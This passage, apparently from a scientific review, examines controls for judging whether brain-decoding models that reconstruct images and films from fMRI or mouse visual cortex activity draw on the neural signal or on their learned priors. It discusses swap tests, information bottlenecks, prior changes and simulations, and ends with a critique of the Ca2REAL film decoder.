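| Score with a response from the same category | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Between-trial dependence | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Within-category dependence | 0 | 0.20 |

Decoder A clearly uses the neural response, but its picture stays the same when one giraffe's response is swapped for the other's. Decoder B's picture does depend on which giraffe the subject saw, but the score doesn't show which details came from the response, so all the spots could still come from its prior.

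The review also suggests dividing Λ by the score's margin above chance, so that studies with different scores can be compared. This is less helpful for pairwise identification. In a large test set, a picture made from the wrong response is closer to the target than to some other photograph about half the time, because wins and losses cancel out. The between-trial null therefore scores about 50% for any decoder. The normalised dependence is then about 1 even if the decoder extracts only the category, so a value of 1 doesn't mean that the whole picture came from the neurons.

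Zeros or random noise used as a null input may look unlike anything in the training data, and a decoder may produce a poor picture for that reason alone. Using a real response from another trial avoids this problem. Retraining the decoder on shuffled pairs of responses and images instead measures how well it can score when the responses carry no information about the images they are paired with.

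Swap tests cannot detect some leaks. In the imagery trials of *NSD-Imagery*, participants see a letter on the screen that indicates which picture to imagine. A decoder trained on such scans could identify the response to the letter and produce the matching picture. Both kinds of dependence would then be positive, even if the scan contained no response to the imagined picture itself. To rule this out, researchers could assign the letters to different pictures and test the decoder again.

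A dependence of zero shows only that the decoder did not use the difference between the responses, which may still be present. Nobody has validated the statistic on independent data, so its false-negative and false-positive rates are unclear. The review covered ten imagery studies, and none of those that reconstructed images clearly reported both versions.

Researchers can also alter part of a response instead of replacing all of it. In *NEURONS++*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed fMRI scans in graded steps, removed the activity of some brain regions and amplified that of others. They report that the decoded content shifted in the expected directions, which is evidence that the decoder does not ignore its input. But an amplified region may produce a pattern unlike any real scan, so the result is better evidence of how the decoder responds to its input than of what ordinary scans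 contain.

### Bottlenecks

Another control limits how much of the neural response reaches the decoder. Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, compressed each scan into a short list of numbers, each a weighted sum of the voxels, and gave the decoder only that list. They trained the weights together with the decoder, then repeated the procedure with lists of different lengths. If a decoder depends on the fine pattern across thousands of voxels, its score should keep rising as the list gets longer.

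Brain-Diffuser, which uses about 14,000 voxels, achieved most of its performance with lists of 30 to 50 numbers. The table shows the results for 50 numbers. The floor comes from training the decoder on random numbers instead of scans, and the ceiling comes from giving the generator the true features, as in the recovery check. DreamSim is a similarity score based on human judgements.

| Score | Floor | Ceiling | Share of full performance with 50 numbers |
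|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder showed a similar pattern. These results make it hard to argue that all the realistic detail in the pictures came from the scans.

Mayo and colleagues conclude that the decoders need surprisingly little information from the brain. But their experiment's 50-number bottleneck limits the number of dimensions, and a few dimensions can carry many bits. About 16 independent directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the 50 numbers. If each direction cut the variance of a separate image feature to a quarter of its original value, it would provide one bit, and the 16 bits together could distinguish about 65,000 equally likely pictures. More precise measurements would provide more bits. A computer typically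 stores each number in 32 bits, so 50 numbers have room for 1,600 bits, and the bottleneck sets no useful limit below that.

Thousands of voxels also don't necessarily contain more information than a short list does. If all 14,000 measured the same brightness with independent, equally strong noise, a decoder could use only their average without losing any information about that brightness. The scans themselves varied in about 2,257 directions by the same measure, but much of that variation could be noise.

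A stricter version would let the bottleneck output only one code from a fixed list. With 1,024 codes, at most 10 bits of information about the stimulus could reach the generator, however elaborate the generator is. Mayo and colleagues say they plan to try a method like this.

The result also depends on the score. SSIM stopped improving early, but for this decoder it could range only from 0.15 to 0.30. When SSIM stopped improving, DreamSim still had a quarter of its performance to gain. Brightness, contrast and edge strength could mostly be decoded from short lists, whereas the class of the largest object became easier to decode as the lists grew. A study that reported only SSIM would miss that improvement.

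Bottlenecks are also less informative when a decoder scores barely above its floor. Mayo and colleagues tested Jerry Tang and colleagues' 2023 decoder, which turns brain scans into text. It needed a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers to reach half its performance on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. This is weak evidence that it uses brain data more fully than the image decoders do, because its scores were close to the floor and the 1,000 numbers varied in only about 5 to 20 independent directions.

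### Repeated samples from one response

A decoder that samples from the posterior can generate many pictures from the same response. Details that stay the same in every picture may come from the response or from the prior, as green grass might. To distinguish the two, researchers can generate a second set of pictures from null inputs, such as responses to other photographs. Suppose a tree appears in 90 of 100 pictures generated from the response to one giraffe photograph. If a tree also appears in 88 of 100 pictures generated from responses to other giraffe photographs, it is probably common to reconstructions of giraffes in general. If it appears in only 30 of those, the response to the first photograph evidently makes a tree more likely.

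When the prior doesn't fit the stimuli, most of the samples can share a feature that the stimulus lacks. In the two-pixel example, the cell responds only to pixel 1, and the decoder's prior gives the two pixels a correlation of 0.9. For a response of 2, the decoder's samples of pixel 2 have a mean of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 0.59, so about 99% of them are positive. If the pixels in the test images are uncorrelated, pixel 2 is equally likely to be positive or negative. Averaged over all responses, the squared error of the decoder's best estimate of pixel 2 is nearly five times what the spread of its samples implies.

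Researchers can check for this by collecting the details that appear in about 90% of the samples and seeing whether about 90% of those details were in the stimuli. In the example, the details would be in the stimuli much less often than in the samples. But a decoder that passes this check on ordinary photographs may still be overconfident about unusual ones.

Agreement between several models has the same weakness. Bauer, Margrie and Clopath (2026), in *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity*, reconstructed ten-second films from about 8,000 neurons per mouse without a pretrained image generator. They started from a grey film and adjusted its pixels until an encoding model predicted the recorded activity. Averaging the reconstructions from seven versions of the model raised the correlation with the true film by 28%, to 0.57. Averaging evidently removed errors that differed between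 the models, but it can't remove an error that all seven share, and all seven were trained on the same recordings.

Bauer and colleagues also found false agreement between reconstructions of different stimuli. They simulated responses to films of random noise and to the same films with light and dark reversed. Accurate reconstructions of such a pair would be opposites. When the noise was too fine for the method to resolve, the two reconstructions resembled each other more than either resembled its own film, so their similarity was not a sign of reliability.

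### Changing the prior

If researchers decode the same response with two different priors, details that appear under only one of them may come from that prior rather than from the response. In the retina, replacing a simple prior with a denoiser improved reconstructions from the same spikes. In the visual cortex, a stronger prior has sometimes made reconstructions worse.

Sobotka and colleagues applied several decoders to responses from the same 8,587 neurons in one mouse. Two of the decoders differ mainly in their image prior. Inverted Encoder searches for an image whose predicted responses match the recorded ones, and Energy Guided Diffusion does the same but uses a pretrained diffusion model to guide the search. The table gives results on 100 test photographs for these two decoders, MindEye2, and MEIcoder, which Sobotka and colleagues developed. Chance is 50% for identification.

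| Decoder | Pixel correlation | Identification, AlexNet layer 2 | Identification, AlexNet layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Encoder | 0.611 | 98.9% | 89.6% |
| Energy Guided Diffusion | 0.495 | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| MindEye2 | 0.560 | 94.6% | 87.8% |
| MEIcoder | 0.679 | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The diffusion-guided search failed to preserve some of the information that the responses contained about the photographs. On a second mouse dataset, the diffusion model again lowered the pixel correlation and the layer-2 score, but raised the layer-5 score from 72.0% to 75.5%. The two methods also use code from different research groups, so they may differ in more than the prior.

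MindEye2, which relies on several pretrained models, sometimes added objects that weren't in the photographs, including a woman's face and a giraffe. These errors aren't visible in its average scores. Comparing its pictures with those of a decoder that has no pretrained generator would at least show which objects to doubt.

Changing the prior doesn't always show whether a detail came from the neural signal. A real detail may disappear because a weaker prior fails to use a faint signal, and an invented one may survive because two generators trained on similar photographs often fill gaps in the same way. Using priors that disagree about the detail would be more convincing. If a generator trained without any images of giraffes still drew a long-necked animal with brown patches, the neural response would be the more likely source.

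### Stimuli that break the prior

The reverse approach keeps the decoder and uses stimuli that its prior makes improbable, such as Dosovitskiy and Brox's blue apple. The cleanest design changes a single detail. For example, researchers could show a photograph of a giraffe and a copy with the spots removed, then decode both responses. If spots appear in the first reconstruction but not the second, repeatedly and for many giraffes, the neural response must have affected whether they appeared. If both reconstructions have spots, the decoder is adding them at least some of the time.

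A failure is harder to interpret because the decoder may be unable to produce a spotless giraffe even when the neural response clearly indicates one. The translators in some fMRI decoders, for example, could output only combinations of their training features. Neurons may also respond differently to strange images than to ordinary ones, so the result may not apply to normal vision.

Sobotka and colleagues tested MEIcoder on artificial patterns unlike the natural photographs it was trained on, and it reproduced their shapes well. The decoder evidently doesn't make every reconstruction look like a natural scene. However, the responses it decoded came from an encoding model rather than a mouse, so the result tests the decoder's flexibility and doesn't show that the animal's neurons carry enough information to reconstruct such patterns.

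### Simulated responses

Simulation is nevertheless useful because researchers can decide exactly what the responses contain, as in the two-pixel example. To test a full decoder of brain scans, they could simulate scans that depend only on which of 40 categories a photograph belongs to, add realistic noise, and run the whole procedure. The simulated scans would contain at most 5.3 bits about the photograph. Any correct detail beyond the category would come from the prior or from luck, so the scores would measure how well the decoder can do with category information alone. If real scans scored no better, the reconstructions would provide no evidence of more detailed information.

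Bauer and colleagues used simulation to find the limits of their method. They predicted responses to noise and to moving stripes with their encoding model, then reconstructed the stimuli with the same model. The simulation had no biological noise or model error, so any loss came from the reconstruction procedure. The procedure failed when the noise stimulus varied over less than one pixel, or 3.4 degrees of the visual field. The finest stripes it could reconstruct had about 0.07 cycles per degree, while mice can see about 0.5. If stripes finer than that limit are missing from a real reconstruction, we therefore can't tell whether the neurons encoded them.

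Such a test is optimistic, because the decoder has a perfect model of the simulated neurons. With real neurons, Bauer and colleagues found that the model's predictions from the reconstructed film matched the recorded activity better than its predictions from the true film did. The search had adjusted the pixels to fit whatever was in the recording, including activity that the model couldn't correctly attribute to the film. Checking a reconstruction by feeding it back through an encoding model can therefore favour a wrong film over the right one.

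Sobotka and colleagues also used a detailed simulation of 46,875 neurons in cat visual cortex. MEIcoder's pixel correlation was still rising when it used all of them. This suggests that larger recordings would help, although the simulation specifies how the neurons work, not how many bits they carry. Inverted Encoder had the highest pixel correlation on the simulated cat, at 0.833 compared with 0.777 for MEIcoder, but it did worse than MEIcoder on both mouse datasets, so a simulation can't fully replace a test on real recordings.

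### Testing a decoder of films seen by mice

Ca2REAL, a decoder from November 2026, shows how much these controls can change the interpretation of a result. In *Decoding spatial and semantic information from large-scale visual cortical activity*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to reconstruct two-second film clips from the activity of 7,863 neurons in the primary visual cortex of one mouse. They measured this activity with calcium imaging, in which active neurons look brighter under a microscope.

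The decoder has two pathways. One turns neural activity into a coarse greyscale film that shows the layout, and the other predicts nine CLIP vectors that describe the content. A pretrained video generator combines their outputs and fills in the detail.

On 178 clips held back from training, Ca2REAL identified the right film in 81.4% of pairwise comparisons, compared with 54.1% for the best of three simpler decoders. It also did better on LPIPS and other scores based on neural networks, but had no systematic advantage on pixel scores such as squared error and SSIM.

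An identification score so far above 50% is good evidence that the recorded neurons influenced the films, but much weaker evidence of detail. Huang and colleagues grouped the test clips into four clusters: portraits, landscapes, motion or buildings, and scenes with low visibility. If the clusters were equally large, a decoder that recovered only the cluster would score about 88%. Ca2REAL outperformed the other decoders on target clips from all four clusters, but that shows it recovered more than the cluster only if the competing clips came from the target's cluster.

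The gap between 81.4% and 54.1% also doesn't measure how much more information Ca2REAL extracted. The simpler decoders produced blurry films, and the scoring network may not have recognised much in them. Researchers could test this by using the blurry films as the layout input to the same video generator. If identification scores rose sharply, much of the gap would have come from the generator making the same information easier to recognise.

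Nor do the other scores settle the matter, since pixel scores tend to penalise a generator's guesses and LPIPS tends to reward sharp pictures.

The scoring features partly resemble those used in training. The content pathway learned to predict CLIP vectors, while identification used SigLIP2, a different network. Both networks learned to match images with text, so they may emphasise similar image features. Ca2REAL also had the highest similarity on DINOv2, which learned without text. This result is reassuring, but raw similarity scores could also be higher for sharp films.

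Blocking each pathway separately gives a better indication. With the measured responses, blocking the content pathway lowered identification by 10.9 percentage points, to about 70%, while blocking the layout pathway lowered it by 26.7 points, to about 55%. Most of the score therefore seems to depend on the layout, which the decoder learned from pixels rather than from CLIP. The resemblance between CLIP and SigLIP2 probably can't explain the main result, unless blocking the layout pathway made the generator fail for some other reason.

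### Training a decoder to depend on the neurons

Huang and colleagues also built a null input into the training. At each step, they compared the generator's error when given the matching response with its error when given a response to a different film. They added a penalty unless the error was at least 0.1 higher with the wrong response.

Without this penalty, the difference in error for the measured neurons fell from 0.175 to 0.0013. At the noise level tested, the generator had apparently learned to remove noise from films almost without using the neural activity, an example of how easily a strong prior can take over during training.

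However, the penalty trains the decoder to perform differently with the right and wrong responses, so that difference is no longer an independent test. The decoder could also produce the difference by getting worse with the wrong response rather than better with the right one. Comparing the identification scores of decoders trained with and without the penalty would show whether the penalty made the reconstructions more accurate.

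### Replacing part of a simulated population

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues trained Ca2REAL on a "virtual population" of 116,705 neurons. They fitted encoding models to 11 separate recordings, used the models to predict responses to the same films, and joined the predictions. Identification rose to 92.8%, compared with about 61% for the best simpler decoder.

This result is weak evidence of how much a mouse's neurons encode. The models' predictions lack the noise of real trials, and no animal ever had this combined response. The researchers also split each ten-second film into five segments before dividing the segments between training and testing, so nearly every test segment must have had another part of the same film in the training set. The simpler decoders had the same advantage and still did poorly, but a decoder with a powerful generator might benefit more from it.

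Recorded responses to the test films were available for about 13% of the neurons. Huang and colleagues replaced the predictions with these recordings, then tried two controls on the same channels.

| Input to the replaceable channels | Identification accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted responses | 92.83% | none |
| Recorded responses to the same film | 91.98% | −0.85 points |
| Zeros | 91.46% | −1.37 points |
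| Recorded responses, shuffled between films | 91.10% | −1.73 points |

The recorded responses did better than zeros by 0.52 percentage points, which suggests that they carried some information the decoder could use. They did better than the shuffled responses, which point towards the wrong film, by 0.88 points. Both differences are small and would need confidence intervals before they could support much. The recorded responses also did worse than the predictions they replaced.

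The test isn't very sensitive either. The other 87% of the channels still held predicted responses to the right film, and removing half of all the neurons lowered the decoder's accuracy by only 3.79 points. Replacing 13% should therefore cause only a small loss, whatever the replacement. Huang and colleagues reasonably conclude only that the recorded responses are compatible with the decoder, not that the virtual population is equivalent to a real recording. A stronger test would train a decoder on the predicted responses of those 13% alone and then give it the recorded ones.

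### How specific are the reconstructed films?

Huang and colleagues also replaced half of the virtual responses with responses to another film. Accuracy fell to 64.96% when the other film was very different, but only to 91.66% when it was the most similar one available. They take this as evidence that the decoder captures gradual differences in content instead of linking each response to one memorised film.

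One would also expect this pattern from a decoder that extracts only general content. It resembles the giraffe example, where responses from the same category were interchangeable. The score adds to the problem because a decoder that reconstructed the similar film instead of the right one would lose the comparison with that film but still win most of the other 944. This is even more likely because SigLIP2 both chose the similar films and scored the results. A much better test of specific detail would be to replace the whole response and then check only whether the reconstruction is closer to the target or to the similar film.

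Huang and colleagues also checked whether moments in a reconstructed clip matched the corresponding moments in the true clip better than other moments in the same clip. This comes closer to separating neural signal from prior, because general content helps little when every moment belongs to the same film. The median accuracy was 51.8% for the measured neurons and 53.6% for the virtual population, where chance is 50%. These results provide little evidence that Ca2REAL recovered how the content changed from moment to moment, although many two-second clips may hardly change, which would make the task difficult for any decoder.
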